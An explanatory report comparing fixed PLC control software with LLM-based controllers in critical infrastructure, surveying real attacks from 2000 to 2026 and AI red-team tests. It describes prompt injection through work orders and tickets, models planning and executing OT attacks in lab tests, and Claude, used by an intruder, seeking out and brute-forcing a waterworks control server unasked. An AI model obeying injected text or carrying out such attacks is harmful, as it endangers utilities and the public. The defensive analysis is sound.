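# How attacks on critical infrastructure change when an AI model replaces fixed control software

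## Industrial control, fixed software and general-purpose AI models

Industrial control is the use of computers to run physical equipment, such as breakers on a power grid, pumps in a waterworks, or robots on an assembly line. Engineers call these computers and the networks that connect them operational technology (OT). In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST attributes many of the differences between OT and office computing to OT's physical effects. A bad command can wreck a machine or injure a person, and operators often cannot clear a fault by restarting the system.

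Since the late 1960s, fixed control software has made many of the routine decisions in OT. It applies written rules and changes only when someone changes its code or settings. Researchers now build systems that leave some of these decisions to a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from broad data and can do many different tasks described in plain language. An AI controller is any AI model whose output sets, approves or directly shapes what equipment does. Installing one changes a plant's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can influence the system.

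### Two meanings of "AI-enabled attack"

People use "AI-enabled attack" for two kinds of attack. In the first, an intruder uses a model to help find a flaw or plan a break-in, and the controller under attack can be entirely conventional. In the second, an AI model is the controller, and the intruder succeeds by steering the model's output. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers both. It predicts a growing number of "AI-enabled attacks on existing IT and OT systems" and lists manipulation of the data, models or software of a plant's own AI as a separate risk.

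A water utility that uses no AI can still be attacked by intruders who use AI as a tool. An attack on an AI controller is possible only at a plant that has one, so the owner can avoid that risk by not installing it. What follows is mainly about attacks on AI controllers. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an intruder may well use one model to attack another. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the same attack would have worked against ordinary software.

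### A power line with too much sun

The later comparisons all use one small example. It follows the set-up in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a simulation study of AI agents on a local power line with many solar plants.

The line carries power from a substation to homes, and the solar plants along it feed power in. That pushes the voltage up near the plants. To a first approximation the rise is

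ΔV ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V

where P is the power that the plants feed in, R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, V is its voltage, and Q is reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work). On a 12.47-kilovolt line, 5 megawatts pushed through 1.5 ohms, with no reactive power, raises the voltage by about 600 volts, or 4.8 percent.

That is nearly the whole allowance. Engineers express voltage as a multiple of the nominal value, and the US standard that Xia uses sets the normal range at 0.95 to 1.05, so the ceiling for a 120-volt household supply is 126 volts. Long periods of high voltage wear out appliances and can make solar plants disconnect, though slightly exceeding the ceiling does not cause an immediate disaster.

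A fixed rule for this line can be very short. If the measured voltage goes above 1.05, the software lowers the export cap (the most power the plants may feed in) by one step. If the voltage then stays well below the limit for a while, the software raises the cap again.

### The layers of control

The rule on the solar line is a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called a setpoint, and an actuator carries out the resulting command. Loops can nest, with one producing the setpoint for another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for supervisory loops and the local loops below them.

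The local controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs. Operators monitor and command many PLCs at once through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In one of NIST's example layouts, a control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed.

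Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model. The table sets the solar line beside the AI uses that CISA lists for each level. The solar line fits the model only loosely, because the model suits a single plant better than equipment spread along a road.

| Purdue level | What sits there | On the solar line | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Voltage sensors, solar inverters | Source of data for training models |
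| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | The controller that applies the export cap | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | The control-room view of the line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide planning, supervision and stored data | Schedules and past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Work orders, e-mail, contracts | LLMs and AI agents for office workflow and data analysis |

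Firewalls between the levels provide much of the protection. For plants that follow the Purdue model, NIST advises firewall rules that stop a Level 4 device from communicating directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0, so an office computer with a virus should have no direct route to a breaker.

Hazardous processes also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that shuts the process down when a limit is crossed, regardless of the main controller's commands. It has its own sensors, logic and final valves or switches. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from all other systems, though NIST notes that some modern versions exchange data with the main controls. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have such systems. Protective relays do a comparable job on power lines, and they can act locally without waiting for the control centre.

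### One cycle of a PLC

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, describes the cycle that every such controller repeats. On the solar line, the cycle works as follows.

1. The PLC copies all its sensor readings into a reserved area of memory. Suppose the voltage reads 1.052. That number now stands for the whole cycle, even if the real voltage moves a moment later.
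2. The program runs from top to bottom, using only the stored readings and its own internal values. It finds that 1.052 is above 1.05 and advances a timer. Once the timer reaches, say, ten seconds, the program writes a lower export cap into a second area of memory.
3. The PLC copies that second area to its output modules, which pass the new cap on to the equipment.
4. The PLC handles network traffic, updates its diagnostic records and resets a watchdog timer, a countdown that runs out if the program hangs.
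5. The cycle starts again.

One cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per cycle, the ten-second delay in the example spans a thousand cycles. The cycle time should also stay constant. López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of 17 years of research on PLC security, that the watchdog puts the PLC into a fault mode if a cycle takes too long.

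### Three properties of fixed software, and what happens to them

The first property of fixed control software is that people can read its rules. Programmers write PLC code in a few standard languages. The most widespread, ladder diagram, grew out of the relay panels that PLCs replaced after 1968. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can also prove that a program meets a stated requirement. The tool that Dantas and colleagues describe does this by k-induction. It first shows that the program meets the requirement in its first k cycles, then that if the requirement has held for any k cycles in a row, it must hold in the next one. Together the two steps cover every future cycle. On the solar line, an engineer could prove this way that the cap never rises while the measured voltage is above 1.05.

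Readable control software can still contain bugs. An earlier version of the same tool found eight when it checked 61 requirements across 13 benchmark programs in under 60 milliseconds. Not everyone can read the software, either. López-Morales and colleagues describe PLC designs as opaque and varied, with some makers running compiled programs in proprietary formats. A proof about the measured voltage also doesn't help when the measurement is false.

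A general-purpose model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a list of rules that an engineer can read. Even with every weight printed out, an engineer would not know at what voltage the model will refuse a request. CISA warns that this opacity makes auditing difficult and treats it as an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT. The weights usually stay the same between updates, so the model is also "fixed" in a narrow sense, but unlike with fixed control software, an engineer cannot work out from the file what it will do.

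Repeatability is the second property. In symbols, a PLC computes

(y, s′) = f(x, s)

where x is the set of sensor readings, s is the internal state (timers, counters, stored values), y is the output and s′ is the state that it carries into the next cycle. The same x and s always give the same y. An investigator who has recorded both can therefore replay the decision.

LLM developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026), a simulation study of voltage control, ran each experiment with three random seeds partly for this reason. An engineer can turn off most of the randomness, but this probably helps less than it seems to, because requests in a working control room will rarely be worded identically, and a reworded request is not guaranteed to get the same decision.

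The third property, that only defined inputs affect y, matters most to an attacker. The programmer sets the list x when writing the program. Work orders are not on the list, so their wording cannot change y. To change y, an attacker has to falsify a reading on the list, alter the settings, or replace the program f.

An LLM accepts any text as input. In *TwinGridShield*, a proposal for checking grid agents' commands before release, Rafy (2026) points out that a grid agent's input mixes trusted instructions with untrusted content, such as equipment descriptions, vendor documents, maintenance tickets or notes attached to alarms. Untrusted text can end up working as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The safety limit may also be only text in the input. In *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), an LLM system for a local power line with solar power and storage, the voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05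 is written in the model's standing instructions, next to the description of the power line. A PLC would instead compare the voltage with those numbers on every cycle.

This also weakens the separation between Purdue levels. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it read data or trigger actions. If the same agent reads office messages and sets export caps, it forms a path from Level 4 down to Level 1, even if every firewall rule between them is correct.

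Unlike an LLM, a narrow learned controller is trained for one process, and its inputs and outputs are fixed sets of numbers. The voltage-control study mentioned above uses both kinds of AI. Its LLM agent works a day ahead from hourly regional forecasts, alongside a second agent that learned a single task by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A narrow controller is about as hard to interpret as an LLM, but it takes no text input and can run without randomness after training. False measurements and tampered training data can still make it act wrongly. CISA places predictive models mainly at Purdue Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at Levels 4 and 5, so a claim that "AI" already runs in many plants may not be about LLMs.

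### Adviser, supervisor, direct controller

How much an attacker gains by misleading a model depends on what the model is allowed to do.

When an AI model serves as an adviser, it recommends an action and a person carries it out. VeraGrid-Agent is close to this pattern, since it runs calculations on the line and then picks one answer from a multiple-choice list.

An AI supervisor changes setpoints itself, while PLCs and other local devices still carry them out. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a case on a simulated grid in which the user tells the agent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The agent disconnects the line, calculates the new power flows and finds voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 times nominal at two points. It then lowers the setpoints of two generators, recalculates and finds no remaining limit violations.

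A direct controller drives the actuator with no PLC logic in between. Slow responses alone make an LLM poorly suited to this role. A model that takes one second to answer misses between ten and a thousand PLC cycles. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of OT, and adds that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Rafy describes two ways an AI adviser can become a supervisor. Someone may automate the workflow, so that recommendations become commands without anyone deciding that they should. Or the operator may see so many sound suggestions that approving them becomes a habit, which psychologists call automation bias. Of the five earlier LLM systems for grid operation that Rafy lists, four can execute actions. These are research systems, so they don't show what operators have installed. The paper on one of them, *Grid-Agent* (2025), describes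 it as an exploration rather than a finished product.

### Why the comparison needs a human in it

An AI model that acts as an adviser or a supervisor replaces very little PLC code, and the PLC keeps running its cycle. The model takes over the work of reading the situation, weighing a request and choosing a new setpoint, which a person in the control room used to do. NIST describes operators and engineers doing this work through their screens. It also lists false information that leads operators to take harmful actions as one of the incidents that an OT system may face.

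A forged work order can mislead an AI model but not a PLC. This comparison is a little unfair, because the same order could also have misled the dispatcher who chose the PLC's setpoint. An AI model used as an adviser or supervisor should therefore be compared with both the PLC and the dispatcher.

| | Fixed control software | Human operator | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of a decision | Written rules that an engineer can read and test | Training, procedures and experience | Learned weights that nobody can read as rules |
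| Same situation twice | Same output | Usually similar; varies with the person and the shift | Often similar; varies with wording and built-in randomness |
| What can influence it | Listed inputs | Anything the operator sees, hears or reads | Any text or data that enters the model's input |
| Checking a doubtful input | Only if a programmer wrote a check | Can phone the crew or send someone to look | Can query the tools that engineers have connected |

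Evidence for the human column is the hardest to find. Xia compares LLM agents with simple scripted rules on identical requests, but does not test human dispatchers on them. Some differences are still plausible. A person works slowly, which leaves time for a colleague to object. Dispatchers at different utilities also have different habits, whereas copies of one model share its weaknesses. The size of these differences in practice is much less certain.

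The comparison also needs the fixed-software column, because some jobs that people now propose for an AI model need neither a model nor a dispatcher. CISA advises owners to ask whether an established tool would be enough before they consider AI.

### The AI agent on the solar line

The short rule for the solar line reacts to a voltage that is already too high. If several plants held well below what they could produce ask the operator to raise their caps, the rule cannot determine whether to agree, because that requires predicting the voltage after the change. A dispatcher can make that prediction with calculation software, but in the example an AI agent makes it.

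Xia simulates the problem on a standard test line with 26 solar plants that have a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Nine of the plants have their own fixed rule, which adjusts reactive power (Q in the formula above) as the voltage changes, so conventional automation keeps running underneath the agent. In each case, the agent receives a request to release two to five neighbouring plants that are producing at most 20 percent of what the sunshine would allow. It can approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a human.

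The agent cannot observe the line directly. Sensors at the substation and a few other points report through SCADA, and the solar plants report their output and voltage through their vendors' cloud services. Demand at each home is largely a forecast. The operator's software uses this data to estimate the voltage everywhere on the line. Predicting the effect of a new cap also requires network records, which show how the wires run and which of the three phases each plant is on. Household smart meters provide a separate set of voltage readings that the agent can request.

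The example includes these numbers and the written material Rafy describes, such as work orders, tickets and messages. One of these might record that a crew has moved part of the line to another substation. The fixed rule could not use this information, which could be vital to the decision but could also be false.

Xia deliberately made the requests difficult. The highest true voltage on the line is between 1.04 and 1.0495 after a safe release, and between 1.0505 and 1.065 after an unsafe one. The error rates therefore describe close calls, and most requests on an ordinary day would be further from the limit. An attacker also needs only a small falsehood in these cases. If the true result of a release would be 1.053, shifting the agent's estimate by less than half a percent of nominal voltage would make it look acceptable.

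## What attacks on fixed control software have required, from 2000 to 2026

Forged work orders don't affect fixed control software, so attackers have had to target its readings, settings, or program, or the screen a person uses to command it. They have targeted all four at real plants since 2000.

The five main cases differ in how the attackers reached the controls, how much they had to know about the process, what the software did with a false command, and how the operators recovered. Security engineers often conclude from cases like these that reaching a controller is easier than causing a chosen physical effect, because each plant has its own equipment, wiring and program. If that is right, the variety of plants has helped protect them, and it matters a good deal whether an AI model can now supply the knowledge that attackers have lacked.

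### Maroochy Shire, 2000: a contractor with a radio

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A new SCADA system let two central computers monitor and command them by radio. But anyone with a suitable radio and the right software could also send messages to the pumps.

*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes the attack by Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the system. He left, applied for a job with the council, and didn't get it. Between late February and late April 2000, he interfered with the stations at least 46 times, using a laptop, a radio and the contractor's own configuration software. Pumps didn't run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computers. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

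Boden needed to know the radio system and how the stations were numbered, and he had learned both at work. The equipment did not check who was sending a message. The receiving computer acted on any message with the right format and a valid station number.

Engineers first looked for faults in the installation, which was reasonable because the system had just gone into service. An investigator then noticed false messages carrying one station's number, visited that station, and found it working normally. Meanwhile, technicians travelled between stations to correct the faults. The attacks ended when police stopped Boden's car and found the equipment in it.

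### Stuxnet: a program written for one plant

Engineers can reprogram a PLC from an ordinary Windows computer, so malware on that computer can reprogram it too. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, did this at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes.

The plant's control network had no internet connection. Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks until it reached a computer that engineers used to program Siemens PLCs, and from there it inserted its own code into the PLCs. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's analysis of the worm, reports that before inserting its code, Stuxnet compared the attached equipment with a detailed description of its target and left the PLC alone if they didn't match.

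That description is the best evidence of how much the attackers knew. Symantec's analysts reasoned that the attackers must have had the plant's design documents and a replica of its control equipment for testing the code. The analysts estimated that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected roughly 100,000 computers, but Natanz is the only site with known physical damage. The lack of known damage elsewhere isn't a direct measure of how hard such an attack is, because Stuxnet was designed to spare other plants. Even without that restriction, though, the altered motor speeds would have had little effect at other sites.

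The PLCs ran the inserted code exactly as they would have run the original. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes how one part of Stuxnet recorded normal sensor readings and played them back during the attack to both the operators' screens and the plant's protective logic, so neither could serve as a fallback. The operators were left with broken machines and no obvious cause. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' counts to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, though Iran has never confirmed a number.

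### Ukraine, 2015: the dispatchers' own screens

By 2015, dispatchers at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies could open and close substation breakers remotely. On 23 December that year, intruders used the same controls to cut power to customers of three companies within half an hour of each other. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cyber response team, reported in its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that the outages affected about 225,000 customers.

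The intruders had begun by e-mailing infected attachments. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) concludes that the intruders then spent six months or more inside the office networks, collecting passwords and learning the three companies' different control programs. On the day of the attack, they logged in remotely and opened breakers through the dispatchers' own software, which accepted the commands because both the commands and the logins were valid.

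The attackers needed very little knowledge of electrical engineering for this, because an open breaker cuts off the customers behind it in any country and on any make of equipment. They put much of their effort into slowing the repair. They corrupted the firmware (the built-in software) of devices that passed commands to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

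Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The damaged automation took much longer to replace, and ICS-CERT reported that the companies were still running under constraints two months later. Manual operation worked because the substations still had hand controls and the crews still knew how to use them, which is not true of every modern grid. In December 2016 attackers cut power in part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with malware that could itself send commands in the grid's control protocols.

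### Triton, 2017: an attack on the safety system

Older safety systems used hard-wired relays, which an intruder cannot change over a network. Many newer ones are programmable, so engineers can update them from a workstation. In 2017 intruders gained remote access to such a workstation at a petrochemical plant, which press reports place in Saudi Arabia, and tried to load their own code onto the plant's safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated, named the malware Triton in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017).

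The controllers communicate using a protocol that their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had not published. FireEye concluded that the attackers had reverse-engineered it and tested their tool beforehand, and that testing would have required hardware and software that few people can obtain. The tool gave them control of only the safety system. To cause physical damage, they would also have had to know which conditions in this plant were dangerous and how to create them through the main controls.

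The attackers never got that far. The safety controllers run copies of the same program on several processors and compare them. When the copies failed a consistency check, some controllers went into their safe state and shut the process down. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. A US indictment made public in 2022 lists two such emergency shutdowns.

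Of the five cases, this is the only one in which fixed software rejected the false program. These controllers also have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming and cannot be turned remotely, but staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming.

### Poland, December 2025

Wind and solar farms are usually unmanned. The local grid operator monitors and commands each one through a substation where it joins the grid. On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more of these substations in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers asked for no ransom.

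At every site, the attackers got in through a firewall whose remote-login page was exposed to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some of the controllers that relay the grid operator's commands and deleted the system files on others. They seem to have automated part of the attack, working through network addresses one by one.

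The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' level of access also created a risk of interrupted generation at the sites. Even losing every affected farm would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

The same attackers also tried to destroy the data of a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network as early as March 2025 and were particularly interested in machines with "scada" in their names. The destructive program started on more than 100 computers, but security software halted it after detecting changes to decoy files it had planted there.

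In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant on the same morning. This attack did stop machinery, shutting down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The attackers got in from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile-phone network that grid operators use to reach remote equipment. The network's configuration let any connected device contact any other, and one of the heat plant's devices still had its default password. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known real attack to use this route, and says the same configuration is common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

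The attackers spent about a week looking around the plant's network. Then they switched several Siemens PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A stopped PLC doesn't run its program, so no rule in that program could prevent the damage. The attackers did not need to know how the turbine worked, and their knowledge of the plant was patchy. They tried and failed to reach some of its motor drives, most likely because they looked for the drives' control pages in the wrong place.

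Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. Starting at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, the staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short and no customer lost heat. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months. The owner had reported the event only for information. It became a cyber case because CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day and suspected a connection.

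Responsibility for the attacks is not fully settled. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure used in the attacks overlaps with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, but it could not establish whether the better-known Sandworm group took part.

### Is a chosen physical effect really the hard part?

The cases look different once they are set side by side according to the effect that the attackers were after.

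| Case | Effect sought | Knowledge needed beyond access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire | Pumps and alarms fail | Radio system and station numbers, learned at work | Repeated spills over two months |
| Stuxnet | Centrifuges fail without an obvious cause | Plant design, normal readings, a test replica | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced (estimate) |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Customers lose power | How to use the dispatchers' programs | 225,000 customers cut off for hours |
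| Triton | Safety system under the attackers' control | Unpublished language, matching hardware, the plant's hazards | Plant shut itself down |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | Production stops | Which devices were PLCs and how to stop them | Turbine down, short outage |

Stuxnet and Triton fit the usual lesson that these attacks require specialist equipment and long preparation, and Triton still failed. The Ukrainian and Polish attackers needed passwords and patience but little process engineering, because they wanted to shut equipment down and most industrial equipment has a way to do that.

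An attacker who has taken over the solar line's controller can stop the plants from exporting power by setting every export cap to zero, without knowing anything about the line. To push the voltage high enough to damage equipment, the attacker would have to know where each plant is, how much power the homes are using at that hour, and which devices will react. In the earlier example, 5 megawatts raised the voltage by 4.8 percent. The same 5 megawatts from a plant closer to the substation, with 0.5 ohms in between instead of 1.5, would raise it by only 1.6 percent, which may well go unnoticed. Solar plants may also disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, so a clumsy attempt at damage could easily cause only a shutdown.

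Some attackers skip even the modest preparation seen in Ukraine. In August 2025 pro-Russian hackers stopped a small hydropower plant near Gdańsk for the second time in a few months. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Hackers Breach Polish Hydropower Plant in Major Cyberattack*, citing Polish reporting, describes how they opened the plant's control interface and moved the operating parameters to their lowest or highest values until the generator halted. The evidence is a video the hackers published themselves, so it deserves some caution, although Polish analysts accepted that it showed a working plant.

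Control screens are designed to make a plant easy to understand. They name each pump and generator and show its current value, and often its permitted range. An attacker who takes over a screen therefore gets much of the process knowledge needed to misuse the plant. The attacker needs no special code, and it makes little difference which PLC controls the equipment.

The usual lesson holds for damage that is precise, delayed or hidden, including the quiet spoiling of a factory's products, but not for simply stopping a plant. Stoppages can still be serious. Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

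The known cases are also a skewed sample. An attacker who reaches a controller and decides to wait does nothing that would make the news, and staff can mistake a successful attack for an ordinary breakdown, as they did at first in Maroochy Shire and Poland. To test the usual lesson properly, we would need to know how many intruders have had access to a plant and failed to do anything with it, and nobody does.

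### What each step of automation gave away

Over these 25 years the attackers' starting point moved further from the equipment. Boden had to be within radio range. Stuxnet's makers had to get an infected drive or laptop into a guarded site. The Polish attackers could start from anywhere with an internet connection, and they reached a heating plant from a wind farm because both were on the same mobile network. The owners installed these connections because remote control saves journeys, and an unmanned wind farm would hardly be practical without it.

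The fallbacks also changed. In Maroochy Shire and Ukraine, people went to the equipment and operated it by hand. At Natanz, the instruments people would have relied on were giving false readings. The petrochemical plant's safety controllers stopped the process automatically, but only because the attackers' code failed a check. In Poland, the operators depended on good copies of their PLC programs. Such backups are a strong defence for fixed control software because the correct program is a known file that engineers can restore within hours.

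In all of these cases except Triton, the fixed software did what the attackers wanted once they controlled it. It carried out valid commands or ran whatever program was loaded on it, without any need for persuasion. To reach it, attackers have needed passwords, network access or malware.

### AI in the hands of attackers

Attackers were using language models to learn about industrial equipment before the Polish attack. CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran, used OpenAI's GPT models to study PLCs, according to Karlsruhe Institute of Technology research summarised in Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025). The researchers found few explicit reports of AI in attacks on the energy sector, but thought this might reflect poor reporting more than rare use.

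The attackers in the Polish case probably used a model too, though not to great effect. On the same day as the energy attacks, they ran a file-destroying script at a manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks an LLM wrote most of it. The comments in the script made no sense. The script overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been quicker.

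#### The Mexican water utility

In a more substantial case, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, analysed more than 350 files from the utility's part of the case and described their contents in *AI in the Breach*.

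The attacker used commercial AI models for different tasks. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran most of the tools, while GPT models processed the stolen data. After breaking into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server linking the office network to the plant's monitoring and control systems, although nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment. It identified the server's purpose, rated it as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and launched a large automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

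In the earlier cases, the attackers decided to disrupt a plant and then learned how. This attacker had shown no interest in or knowledge of industrial systems, and the model supplied the idea of attacking them and the background knowledge. That may be a bigger change than faster programming, since it could lead an ordinary data thief to try to break into a waterworks.

However, Claude supplied general knowledge of the sort found in manuals. It identified that the server led to pumps and drains, but there is no indication that it had information about which pump mattered or what would happen if that pump stopped.

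Claude made the programming faster. It wrote a single program of 17,000 lines with 49 modules and improved it throughout the intrusion. Dragos estimates that work which would normally take days or weeks took hours. It also says that the methods were all publicly known and that it has seen no fully autonomous AI attacks on industrial plants in its investigations. Dragos sells network monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough, and in this case a password was enough protection. Its finding that the AI brought no new industrial capability is more convincing because it does not obviously help sales.

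#### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were preparing to strike Siemens PLCs in the United States. The warning covers all the main models of the widely used S7 line, including versions meant for safety systems. The most heavily targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

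The attackers use internet-scanning services to find PLCs that their owners have left exposed to the internet. They use AI to write scripts from public information about known weaknesses, and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Some of the tools can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies assess that the attackers are probably exploring targets and refining their methods so they can disrupt plants later. The advisory does not describe any plant that lost production.

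It also states that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write working attack scripts, but gives no measurements. The agencies have intelligence they can't publish, so an outsider has to take the claim partly on trust. The advisory recommends that owners take their PLCs off the internet, install updates, set passwords and watch for unexpected connections. These countermeasures are much easier to judge because they are familiar. An owner who had followed such advice ten years ago would have closed most of the openings the advisory describes.

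### Tests of AI attackers

Real cases are limited to what attackers happened to try. Laboratory tests can show what models are able to do, as long as readers account for what the testers gave the model in advance.

The most widely reported figures come from Frenos, a cybersecurity vendor that tested ten models on attacks against water and power systems. Only the three best models produced workable plans in about nine out of ten attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, and 576 simulated runs. The nine-in-ten rate therefore applies only to the complete plans, about 15 percent of the tests.

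| Models in the Frenos study | Success rate for attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company can't cut off a user who misuses it. Frenos did not name the models. A low score doesn't necessarily mean low ability, because a model may have refused to help. Press accounts also label the middle group differently. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) gives the impression that the most advanced models did worst, while Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* describes all six commercial models as frontier systems.

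According to Key4biz, Frenos gave each model a description of the target, a starting point inside it, a list of possible actions and a goal, and asked it to put the steps in a workable order. In Ukraine the attackers needed months to collect this kind of information, and Stuxnet's makers probably needed stolen design documents. The study therefore tests how well models plan an attack once the slowest part, collecting the information, is done. Frenos reports that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the results do not show an AI finding and attacking a real plant on its own.

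The study also separates coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of its attempts that worked. A model in a simulation can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, but in a real plant those failures may set off alarms or crash a fragile controller, revealing the intruder. Consistency is probably the better guide when an attacker needs to avoid detection, and coverage when the attacker does not mind being noticed.

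*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that can already reach a PLC can use that access to cause lasting physical harm. Agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3 percent) on real commercial PLCs connected to simulated processes.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy with a large security business, built an isolated replica of a factory network with real controllers and a robotic arm. It told the AI models only which network ranges were in scope. The models achieved all eight of the company's goals, Help Net Security reports, and in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A person had to approve each physical action beforehand, and the replica had no staff on shift who might have noticed something unusual.

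The models in that test relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal communication functions. Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed them down, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop, but the models often found another way. One model found a single SCADA gateway with open connections to fourteen devices, including every PLC the model had identified. A skilled human intruder would have found the gateway just as useful, but without AI the work normally takes several specialists a number of days.

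Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt known attacks to new PLC models. They succeeded, but they had to contribute much of their own expertise and spent more than $500 on the AI models. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* concludes that this is impractical for ordinary criminals. The expense seems a weak reason, since a single specialist earns more than that in a week. The need for expert guidance is a better reason, though it is also the obstacle most likely to shrink as AI models improve.

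*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a company network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. An attacker can therefore gain some extra success just by spending more money, but each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

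### What AI changes for the attacker, and what it leaves alone

Attacks on fixed control software take less effort and time to prepare with AI. The Mexican case, the Booz Allen test and the US advisory all support this, and they come from parties with different interests. The evidence that more people can now carry out such attacks is weaker. It consists of one data thief's failed attempt, the agencies' judgement, and warnings such as *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, expects AI to increase the number of capable attackers. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on US water utilities or the British power plant to AI. The attackers apparently either managed without AI or used it without anyone noticing.

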